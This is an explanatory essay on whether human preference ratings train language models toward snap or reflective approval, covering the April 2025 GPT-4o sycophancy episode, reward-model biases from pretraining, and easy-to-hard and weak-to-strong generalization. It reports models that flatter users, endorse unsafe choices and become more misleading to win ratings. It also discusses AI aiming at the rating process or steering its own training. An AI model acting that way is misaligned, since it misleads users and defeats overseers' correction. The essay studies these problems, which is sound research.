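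The researchers measured this most closely in simulations, using small language models in place of unreliable people. On school mathematics problems, accuracy under DPO fell from 35.9% after one round to 34.1% after four, while refinement rose from 36.5% to 37.9%. Three versions of DPO designed for less reliable comparisons also lost accuracy, finishing between 33.9% and 35.3%. Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods suit random mistakes, whereas their simulated raters made systematic ones. The comparisons were still necessary, because performance got worse when the researchers replaced examples with the model's answers without asking anyone.

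Refinement improves the examples as long as raters choose the better answer more than half the time, a condition that matters more here than it did in the experiment. The time-limited workers seem to have done so comfortably, since the human results looked most like simulations with unreliable examples but reliable comparisons. When most raters choose the worse answer, as in the garlic oil example, refinement will put that answer into the training data.

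The study also tested only DPO, so reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might do better. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the final answers in the human experiment, so the result shows that refinement produced answers GPT-4o preferred. The workers might not have endorsed the same answers after research.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user *sycophancy*.

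The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer, which is about as quick as a rating can be. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new reward, together with other changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs data contributed.

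Before the update was released, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to trust those users and released the update. If training and testing both rely on people's immediate reactions, a bias that affects those reactions can go unnoticed in both, as apparently happened here.

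A few days earlier, OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

### Flattery in 2026

Sycophancy has persisted beyond that update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research on personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,500 people and found that an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user already leaned towards. They then sent the experiment's standard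 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average these were about as sycophantic as the first chatbot, and newer models were no worse than older ones.

By contrast, Gubailovsky's Russian news article for TechInsider, *AI Models No Longer Make Up References, but Flatter More and More*, describes a Stanford study in which sycophancy was one of three weaknesses of language models that had grown over time. Both findings may be right, because researchers measure sycophancy in very different ways. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, looked at the slant of a model's first reply about a decision, which may not reflect how readily the model gives in during an argument.

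Quick ratings may also be less to blame than the GPT-4o episode suggests. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. After training on example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

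One of the benchmarks measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. All three models did this more often straight after pretraining (59% to 78%) than after training on examples (51% to 61%). This is some evidence against the idea that pretraining supplies considered values and ratings corrupt them. But training on examples made the models more sycophantic on the other two benchmarks, which measure how much a model agrees with users' opinions and protects their self-image.

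The study weakens the case against ratings but does not settle it. Developers may take example answers from existing models, as OpenAI says it does for some of its own. If those models learned from human ratings, the examples could pass on a preference for flattery. The study also compares whole stages of training, so it does not separate the effect of quick human ratings from that of other preference data.

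People don't always reward more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a second version of their chatbot to be more sycophantic, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Immediate ratings may therefore rise with some flattery but fall with more. Although the ordinary chatbot was slanted, it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together and made their answers to factual tasks more accurate. The researchers think people learned from its information and adjusted for the flattery.

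### Haste, missing facts and questions of value

In both Wen and colleagues' experiment and the simulated shop, the model favored approval over truth when the two conflicted. If models naturally acquired the reflective target from flawed ratings, the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment should have become more correct, or at least no more misleading, and the model in the shop should have kept telling customers the truth. These results are the strongest evidence so far against relying on models to learn the reflective target unaided.

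It is less clear that haste was responsible. In Wen and colleagues' study, one of the rewards for the reading task came from people with no time limit, and training on it raised the later raters' error rate by about 16 points, compared with 7 for Chatbot Arena. The two rewards differ in other ways, but the result fits the psychological evidence that more time with the same material seldom corrects a wrong first answer. Liang and colleagues changed what raters knew but not how much time they had. Ye and colleagues did limit workers' time, but had no group of unhurried workers for comparison. None of these studies varied only the time given to the same raters. If missing knowledge is the main problem, slowing raters down would help less than giving them evidence, as assisted rating tries to do.

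The models in the two clearest failures were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained them on narrow tasks full of conflict cases. A larger model may be better at predicting what people would say on reflection. If its training covers many kinds of request and conflict cases are rare, the ratings would also be less likely to train it away from that standard. But a more capable model could also be better at finding arguments that convince a rater who has only three minutes.

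These failures also concern facts. Whether a television has 8K resolution can be checked, and a customer who needs it will still need it after further thought. Questions of value have no factual answer to check against, and people may revise what they want as well as what they believe. Only the GPT-4o episode involved ratings of personal advice on that scale, and OpenAI's accounts describe no attempt to ask users later whether they still endorsed the answers they had liked.

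## The argument that pretraining makes considered values easier to learn

The small models in the last section became more misleading when approval and truth diverged. A model that understood what people value before anyone rated its answers might learn something better from the same ratings. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued for this in *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay that asks whether ordinary training could produce an AI with good values even if nobody found a special method. He put the chance at about 10%.

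The essay is older than ChatGPT, but it assumes roughly the kind of training developers now use, with prediction first and a much smaller amount of human feedback afterwards.

### From prediction to a concept of values

Wentworth begins with an imaginary model that predicts what people will do by simulating every molecule in their bodies. In one sense the model contains all the information about their values, because their values affect what they do. But it would be hard to turn those values into a goal for a machine, because nothing in the simulation marks which patterns of molecules make up a value. So a model can predict people well without having a usable concept of their values.

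The same is true of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest has no simple label for "tree", but real neural networks that learn only by predicting do form a simple concept of a tree, which researchers can find in a single neuron or in one direction in the network's internal activity. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. The exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no predictable difference a mile away, because noise in the air obscures its effect. A network cannot track every molecule, so it relies on such summaries, and different networks tend to arrive at the same ones.

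The argument is less certain for values than for trees. Wentworth thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that values are part of it much as a branching pattern is part of a tree. He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of system, including neural networks, would form a simple internal concept of human values just by learning to predict. This is plausible for language models, since it is hard to predict how a letter of complaint will continue without some idea of what its writer wants.

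In comments on the essay, Wentworth said most readers had missed the distinction between values and the things people care about. He was confident that those things, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident about values, which differ more between cultures than ideas of what counts as a tree. A model could therefore share all our concepts of things and still have no simple concept of how we weigh them, which is what people express when they rate something.

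### Why poor ratings might help

The second half of the argument is about feedback. Any data on what people want is only a proxy for it. The usual response is to look for better data, but Wentworth considers what would happen if the data were very noisy.

Suppose the ratings are so noisy that they fit two explanations equally well. One is that raters choose what accords with human values, and the other is an exact account of how the raters behave, including their bad habits. A learner starting from nothing would have no reason to favour the first. A learner built on a pretrained model already has a concept of human values, and can score well by using it, in Wentworth's phrase, "as a proxy for our proxy". It might never learn the raters' habits.

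As a comparison, one commenter on the essay imagines someone who doesn't speak your language getting your attention and pointing to two power outlets. You would assume they meant power outlets, although they could have meant places where you shouldn't put a screwdriver. Two examples are enough because you already have the concept. Another commenter makes the point in terms of learning theory. If values are short to describe using the features a model has learned from prediction, the model needs fewer labels to learn them. It still needs some labels, along with a correct account of how they relate to values.

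For this to work, the ratings must be good enough to distinguish human values from the model's other concepts, but not good enough to reveal the details of the rating process. Wentworth says there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. He expects most objectives people train on to fail, because the learner would need only a little data to detect that they differ from human values. Developers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but this would favour systems that look good to developers, which is the original problem.

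If a simple concept of values does form, Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that training would make the model aim at it. Multiplying this by his 70% chance that the concept forms gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. He roughly halves the overall figure for the long run, when AI systems would be designing their successors. Even if the approach worked, developers would have no sure way of knowing.

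### From human values to considered approval

"Human values" is a vaguer phrase than "what people would endorse on reflection". One commenter separates two meanings. The first is whatever people mean when they use the phrase. A language model has certainly learned this, but the commenter calls it "a horrific mess" of contradictions, with a good deal of showing off and group loyalty. The second is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after a very long reflection, and the commenter admits to having no idea what that is.

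A reflective verdict takes more thought than the first and far less than the second. Ordinary text contains many such verdicts, including product reviews written after a year of use, newspaper corrections, and letters from people who regret taking advice. A model could plausibly learn a concept of considered approval from these during pretraining.

But Wentworth's argument also requires that the model be able to predict how new information would change someone's verdict. The simulated deliberations described earlier cast doubt on this ability, because the simulated people often changed their minds far too much or in the wrong direction. The model must also use the concept when choosing its answers, which it may not do even if it has learned the concept.

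The argument also requires considered approval to be easier to learn from the ratings than immediate approval. This is far from obvious, because the same pretraining text is full of advertising, flattery and sales talk, from which a model can learn what pleases people immediately. Steven Byrnes, who researches possible AI designs resembling the brain, doubts that the goal we want is the simpler one. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, but Byrnes expects a system to learn the second first, because people visibly react when they catch someone misleading them. If he is right, pretraining might even make immediate approval the easier one to learn.

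The reflective target also needs a limit on how the model may influence the person. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes points out that people's goals are partly unsettled and open to manipulation, and that a principled line between good counsel and manipulation is very hard to find. Telling the garlic rater about botulism is clearly good counsel. But a person deciding whether to leave a job might end up endorsing either choice, depending on which true facts they heard first. A model that aimed only at eventual approval could get it by choosing which facts to present first.

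### How many ratings would cancel a head start

Suppose pretraining favours the reflective target by 20 bits, a figure invented here to illustrate how long such an advantage might last once the ratings arrive. Each bit doubles the odds, so before training on any ratings, the learner assigns the reflective target about a million times the probability of the snap target (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

The learner then sees people's choices between pairs of answers. In conflict cases, raters take the snap option 80% of the time. Both hypotheses allow for 20% error, so raters should take the snap option in 80% of these cases if the snap target is correct and in 20% if the reflective target is correct.

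A choice of the snap option is then four times as likely under the snap target as under the reflective target (0.8 against 0.2). That is worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits in favour of the snap target. A choice of the reflective option is worth 2 bits the other way. On average, each conflict label favours the snap target by

**0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits**

Dividing 20 by 1.2 gives 16.7, so about 17 conflict labels cancel the advantage. Another 17 would favor the snap target by about a million to one. Labels from ordinary cases don't change the odds, because both targets predict the same choice. If 5% of ratings are conflict cases, the learner reaches its 17th conflict label after about 340 ratings.

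| Share of ratings that are conflict cases | Ratings needed to cancel 20 bits |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 85 |
| 5% | about 340 |
| 1% | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | about 17,000 |
| None | no number is enough |

Real training sets are much larger than 340 ratings. In a set of 10,000, as in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, a 20-bit advantage would last, on average, only if fewer than about 1 in 600 ratings were conflict cases. If 5% were conflict cases, the advantage would have to be 600 bits. Doubling the advantage only doubles the number of labels needed to overcome it, so a strong prior lasts long only where conflict cases are rare.

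The result also depends on how often raters make mistakes. If they chose the snap option in 60% of conflict cases, each label would favour the snap target by only 0.4 bits, and it would take 50 labels to cancel the reflective target's advantage. At 50% the labels would favour neither target, and below that they would favour the reflective one. Rater mistakes therefore do damage mainly when they come from a shared bias.

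Noise can still protect the advantage, as Wentworth hoped. If both hypotheses allowed for 40% error instead of 20%, while raters still took the snap option 80% of the time, each conflict label would provide about 0.35 bits of evidence on average. The learner would dismiss more of the evidence as carelessness and would need about 57 conflict labels instead of 17.

The same arithmetic suggests that Wentworth's window can exist. An unrelated goal, such as preferring answers with an even number of words, would disagree with the reflective target in about half of all cases. If raters choose correctly in 80% of ordinary cases, each disagreement in those cases provides an average of 1.2 bits of evidence against the unrelated goal. The first 340 ratings would include about 160 such disagreements, providing more than 190 bits in total, so the learner could reject this goal well before the snap target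 caught up. The learner would take much longer to reject a goal that nearly always agrees with the reflective target, such as preferring answers that sound kind.

This argument assumes an ideal learner that weighs two hypotheses by the rules of probability and treats each label as separate evidence. Real training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, and nobody knows how closely it follows those rules. It can also produce a mixture of the two hypotheses. For example, if every conflict case involved a confident tone, a model might learn to favour confidence and otherwise keep to reflective verdicts. The 20-bit figure does not come from any measurement, although researchers have measured some of what reward models keep from pretraining.

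The example also assumes that the learner can tell which answer people would endorse on reflection. A model that doesn't know garlic oil is dangerous would expect the confident answer to win under either target, so it would learn nothing from the rating about which target to adopt. A model that knows about botulism would see that the two targets favour different answers, and the rating would push it towards the snap target. Knowing more makes the reflective target easier for a model to represent, but it also lets the model notice more of the evidence against that target.

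### Errors that a model can learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, makes the main objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best explanation of their ratings includes the errors, and a system that learns the ratings faithfully will learn the errors too. He adds that perfectly maximising such ratings would be fatal.

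The word "compactly" matters in the worked example because the more regular raters' errors are, the smaller the advantage that pretraining can provide. One way to specify the snap target is to start with the reflective target and add a description of raters' errors, so the reflective target's advantage is roughly the length of that description. Twenty bits can pick out one description from about a million, which might well be enough for "give extra credit for a confident tone" in a model that already has those concepts. If errors followed no pattern, the model would need extra bits to describe each one, and would do better to treat them as noise.

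Yudkowsky also thinks that what people would want on full reflection is too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. Wentworth's argument partly answers this, because ratings would only have to select a concept that the AI had already learned in pretraining. The answer works only if pretraining does teach such a concept, and Wentworth believes Yudkowsky would deny that it does.

Wentworth himself largely accepts the objection about ratings. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue with Eli Tyre, he expects an AI to form a human-like concept of happiness without any labels, but to aim at the rating process instead, because that gets more reward wherever the two goals differ. If raters knew everything, the goals would never differ in training, and which one the AI learned would depend on something else, such as which is simpler.

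Tyre asks why a reward that is slightly wrong in a predictable way should be so dangerous. Wentworth replies that an approximation would be fine if it held everywhere, but human ratings are far off in some situations. He gives everyday examples of people misjudging their own experience, such as a day at a theme park where queues might take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of his memory of it. Such mistakes are mild, but they show that people's sincere ratings of their own lives can be wrong.

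Tyre is only partly persuaded. Early in training, a model has no clear picture of its raters and might learn simpler lessons, such as that hurting people is bad. Those lessons might last. But Tyre notices that this only works if the model generalises by the right amount. If it generalises too little, it may learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives without learning the same about birch-handled ones. If it generalises too much, it may treat the raters' dislike as the only thing these cases have in common.

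### Whether reward becomes the goal

Yudkowsky's warning about maximising ratings applies only if training produces an AI that tries to maximise them. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that training usually doesn't produce such an AI. On his account, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and the trained system need not care about reward at all. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake. Similarly, developers could use a reward that expresses human values imperfectly, as long as it builds the right habits of thought.

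Turner adds that an AI could protect values it acquires early. If an AI came to care about bananas partway through training, it would have a reason to steer the rest of its training so that it kept caring about them. An AI that acquired considered values early might hold on to them in the same way. Turner says this is not an airtight argument for safety, and he still worries that training will instil the wrong values.

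His reply applies better to the policy than to the reward model. Training corrects a reward model whenever it mispredicts a rating, so the worked example fits it fairly well. The policy learns from rewards for answers it writes. If it never writes the confident garlic answer, no reward can strengthen the habit that would produce it. Starting from a well-informed pretrained model could therefore help by making such answers rare.

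But if the policy sometimes writes the confident answer and scores well for it, training will strengthen that habit whether or not the policy wants high scores. Wen and colleagues' models became more misleading, and they needn't have cared about ratings for that to happen. Turner's reply is a good reason to doubt that a model trained on biased ratings must become obsessed with them, but a weaker reason to expect the model to resist the bias.

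Turner's general claim is also disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern argued that reward is the goal for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The questioner asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms behave this way.

### Whether models already judge as people would after a day

In a 2025 exchange, Byrnes and his readers discussed how well existing models judge moral questions. Byrnes was writing about future AI systems that would learn continually, and about whether a concept such as "human flourishing" could safely guide them in a world very different from today's. He argued that people decide whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing by consulting their own reactions until they reach a view. The concept seems to extend easily to new cases because, for them, it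 means little more than "good". An AI without human-like social and moral instincts would lack these reactions, and Byrnes expected it to make surprisingly blatant mistakes.

One reader thought this underrated current models. The reader guessed that after a day of reflecting on how the future might go, Byrnes's moral judgment would be closer to that of Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model, than to most people's judgment after a day of reflection. The reader gave a 70% chance that, after much longer reflection, most people would end up close to one another, and closer to Byrnes than to the model. The reader also warned that an AI as poorly aligned as Claude 4 Opus should not control the future.

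Another reader went further, preferring a ruler with Claude Opus's morality to a randomly chosen human, and argued that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, both of which a model can learn from text. For most of history, people's instincts did not stop them from accepting slavery, even when they saw it every day.

Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about part of the problem in the wrong way. He considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating human writing. But he expects reinforcement learning to play a growing part in training and to weaken the influence of that imitation. He had also anticipated the counterevidence that a language model may give sensible answers about a bizarre future. He argued that such questions are less new to the model than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's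 reactions to it.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* takes a similar view to Byrnes's readers, concluding that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. It suggests that doubters try a moral problem of their own on a capable model. That is a reasonable test of whether the model's reasoning is impressive, but people may be impressed by the same confidence and polish that mislead raters.

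Researchers could test the reader's guess about one-day judgments fairly easily by asking people for quick verdicts, giving them a day with the relevant facts and objections, and comparing their final verdicts with the model's predictions. Nobody in the exchange had done this. The guess was also about how closely a model's views match those of one AI researcher, Byrnes, who may have more in common with the people who train such models than most people do. A model could agree with Byrnes and still be bad at predicting what a particular rater would approve after a day's thought.

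Even a successful test would leave two gaps in the case for pretraining. A model that judges flattery thoughtfully when asked about it may still flatter a user who seems to want it. Claude 4 Opus had also been trained further after pretraining, including on written principles, so a good score would not show how much of its judgment came from pretraining.

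## What reward models keep from pretraining, and how far easy labels reach

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it may keep some of that model's leanings. To find out how much of a reward model's judgment comes from pretraining, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, took models pretrained by different companies, trained them on the same human preferences, and looked at which differences remained.

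### Scoring every word

Reward models normally score whole answers, but Christian and colleagues had them score every token in their vocabulary as a reply to a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Sorting the scores ranks all the possible replies. In earlier work with this method, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" highest.

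To see whether this was a fluke, the researchers tested ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and others on Gemma. They used a psychologists' dictionary that sorts words into "agency" words, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and "communion" words, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship). They phrased the question in 54 ways, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

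For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for questions about the worst thing. This suggests the models were responding to what the words mean, since a model that favored the word "love" regardless of its meaning would have ranked it high for both questions.

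The two groups' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (the effect size). If the rankings in each group followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The groups also had much in common. Communion words took up an average of five of the top ten places for Gemma-based models and 3.7 for Llama-based ones, which also had an average of 2.3 agency words there. Llama-based models ranked freedom higher than Gemma-based ones did, but they still had more communion words than agency words in their top ten.

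A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less clear results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction when the question was about the worst thing, so they may partly reflect a preference for certain words regardless of the question.

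### Tracing the difference to the base models

The same split between agency and communion appeared in the language models that the reward models were built on. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to these words as answers. They found the split both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those that had only been pretrained.

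To compare more models, they treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward model. If one model gives a word probability p and the other gives it probability q, the word's score is:

**½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)**

If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40%, the score is 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35 with natural logarithms. The first factor stops meaningless words from dominating. A word that Llama is a thousand times more likely to use, but that both models almost never use, gets a score close to zero. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the score identified them.

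They then compared every Gemma 2 model with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, 21 pairs in all. In every pair, "Freedom" leaned towards Llama and "Love" towards Gemma, and the gap generally grew as the models got larger.

### The same ratings on different models

The ten reward models came from several developers, who used different data and methods. To control for these differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and preference data. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons. They also took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another, Unified Feedback.

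The gap between the two models narrowed as they trained on the Skywork data. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model did the same for communion words such as "families". But about a third of the way through training, before the models had seen every comparison once, the rankings settled and the gap stopped narrowing.

The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. Closing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did, and about 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap. With the Skywork data, Qwen's gap did not narrow and may have widened.

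Christian and colleagues also examined two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The two still differed strikingly, but their developers had used a method meant to preserve each language model's original abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

These experiments are good evidence that a model's starting point affects what it learns from people's ratings, even after tens of thousands of them. The controlled runs began from instruction-trained models, so some of the difference could come from instruction training. But the difference also appears in the versions that were only pretrained, which suggests that much of it comes from pretraining.

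The result also fits the earlier calculation, in which a head start from pretraining lasts as long as few ratings count against it. Ordinary preference data mostly compares long answers to practical requests, and probably few of those comparisons involve whether love matters more than freedom. Nobody counted them, so we can't infer from the 100,000 figure how strong the head start was. The head start might also be very different for flattery or confident errors, which ratings involve much more often.

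### What survives need not be considered

The pretraining route works only if what persists is also closer to what people would endorse on reflection. Christian and colleagues did not test this, since they collected no reflective verdicts. It also isn't obvious what such a verdict would be here, because after a day's thought some people would put love first and others freedom.

The disagreement between the models is a mild problem for this route. Wentworth's argument relies on different networks forming the same concept of human values. These models evidently have similar concepts of love and freedom, since both put the words on the appropriate side of a question about the best or worst thing. But they give the two values different weights, and Wentworth was least confident that networks would agree on weights. If two models rank the values in opposite orders, at most one can match a given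 person's reflective ranking, and a developer can't tell which from the ratings the models share.

Besides raters' considered values and their errors, a reward model's score can therefore include a leaning from pretraining, which the earlier equation left out. This leaning might offset raters' errors in some cases and add to them in others. A model pretrained on a lot of careful medical writing might score the confident garlic oil answer lower than the raters did, while one pretrained on a lot of advertising might score it even higher than they did.

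One-word answers are also very different from what the behaviour test measures. The earlier work found similar leanings in answers of several tokens, but Christian and colleagues did not train a policy with these reward models to see whether its advice changed.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Pretraining could also let developers collect ratings only on cases that people judge well, and rely on the model's existing knowledge to extend them to cases that people judge badly. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. In the garlic oil example, developers would train the model on food safety questions that any rater can answer, such as whether to eat raw chicken, and hope it then handles botulism correctly.

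Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on school science, university science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They sorted questions into easy and hard in several ways, including by school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They gave one copy of a model easy examples with correct answers and another copy hard ones, then tested both on hard questions. Their measure was the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy examples also provided:

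**(score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)**

If a model scored 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the share would be 80%. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the researchers found shares between 70% and 100%, often with only eight or ten examples in the prompt. Easy examples could be better when hard ones were more expensive or more often mislabelled. For instance, easy examples with 10% wrong labels gave better results on hard questions than hard examples with 20% wrong labels.

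Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, because so few examples cannot teach it university physics. They suggest that a model may have an internal representation of truthfulness that applies to both easy and hard questions. Trivially simple examples in the right format had a different effect, so the model was learning more than the answer format.

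The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On university science questions, eighth-grade science examples provided 74% of the benefit of university-level examples, and third-grade examples provided 57%. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

### Judging hard solutions after learning from easy ones

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, so a reward model might generalise from easy problems to hard ones better than a policy. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on competition mathematics problems with five official levels of difficulty. They trained a reward model to judge each step of a solution, using only problems from levels 1 to 3. They then used it to score solutions at every level while training a seven-billion-parameter policy.

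| Training of the policy | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example solutions to easy problems only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then rewards for correct answers to easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Or rewards for correct answers at every level | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
| Or rewards from the step-by-step reward model, at every level | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

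The final 34.0% beat the previous best result for a comparable model, 33.0%, which came from training on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 262 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% means the model solved three more of them, compared with about 23 more easy ones. A different learning algorithm reached the same three figures while practising only on easy problems, so the reward model's scores on hard problems may not have contributed much to this result.

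Sun and colleagues found stronger evidence when they used the reward model to choose among solutions instead of to train the policy. They had the policy write many solutions to each problem, then compared a simple majority vote on the answer with a vote that gave more weight to solutions the reward model scored highly. The weighted vote did better, and by a larger margin on hard problems. With a 34-billion-parameter model and 1,024 solutions per problem, they reached 52.5%. A reward model trained on easy problems could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones on harder problems, even though this added little to what the policy could solve in a single attempt.

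### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They argued that questions people find easy are not always easy for models, so earlier studies may have confused the two kinds of difficulty. They used a method from educational testing to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on published results from thousands of language models on six sets of test questions. The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model's ability and the question's difficulty in place of the two answers' scores. These difficulty estimates had little relation to human measures such as school grade or question length. The researchers then sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested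 it on the other nine.

Training mostly helped on groups of questions close in difficulty to the group the model was trained on. On questions from many academic subjects, a model trained on the easiest group improved on other easy groups but did much worse on groups from about the middle of the difficulty range upwards. When the difficulty gap was large, training sometimes made the model worse. The pattern was similar in seven models from two families, though results varied by subject. On arithmetic word problems, transfer was moderate in Qwen models and almost absent in most tests of Llama models.

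The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, so there may have been less knowledge left to bring out. They also trained every parameter for five passes over the data, while Hase and colleagues often just put a few examples in the prompt. Light training may bring out what a model already knows, while heavier training fits it more closely to the kind of examples it was trained on.

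In human feedback, people decide which cases count as easy. Difficulty for people barely correlates with difficulty for models, so a set of cases that people find easy will include some that models find hard. Such a set might cover more of the range of difficulty for models than any of Kordi and colleagues' ten groups, which would make their result less discouraging for human feedback.

But transfer can also weaken as problems get harder for people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models on chess puzzles that human players find easy. The models improved on easy and moderately hard puzzles, but on the hardest they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse. The training used up to 50,000 puzzles, which again suggests that a large amount of easy data can bias a model towards easy cases.

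### Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

Chess was a side experiment for Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI. Their main question was whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since such systems did not exist, they used a weak model in place of the human and a strong model in place of the future system. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
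2. Train a large pretrained model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The small model and the well-trained large model differ in score, and the result is the fraction of that gap the large model recovers when it learns from flawed labels. If the small model scores 60%, the well-trained large model 80%, and the large model trained on flawed labels 70%, the fraction is one half. If the large model copied the small one perfectly, including its mistakes, the fraction would be zero.

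Researchers trained GPT-4 on 22 sets of language tasks using labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On some tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels, and on others it recovered less. The median was about 25% for the smallest supervisor. Rewarding GPT-4 during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised that median to nearly 80%. A model can therefore learn more from flawed labels than the labels contain, which the researchers called *weak-to-strong generalization*. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes this to the two models knowing different things. A large model that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a small one at 70% and end at 75%, because each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong.

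Results were worst on the task closest to ordinary RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the gap between the models was large, the large model often improved at first, then got worse before it had seen all the labels once, as it began to learn the small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for systems more capable than people.

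The correct answers in that task were human preferences, including quick judgments. Recovering the whole gap would have meant predicting people's ratings very well, which is quite different from predicting what they would say on reflection.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) later made the hopeful part of this result more precise. It studies a simplified reward model whose pretraining has narrowed down where the right feature lies but hasn't identified it. The paper proves that training on a weaker model's labels can efficiently lead the reward model to that feature without erasing other things it has learned. This is close to what the pretraining route needs. However, the proof assumes that the weaker model has already learned the right feature closely, and it guarantees only that the reward model's error falls to a level that depends partly on the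 weaker model's own errors. It doesn't cover a supervisor that consistently rewards the wrong thing.

### Random errors and systematic ones

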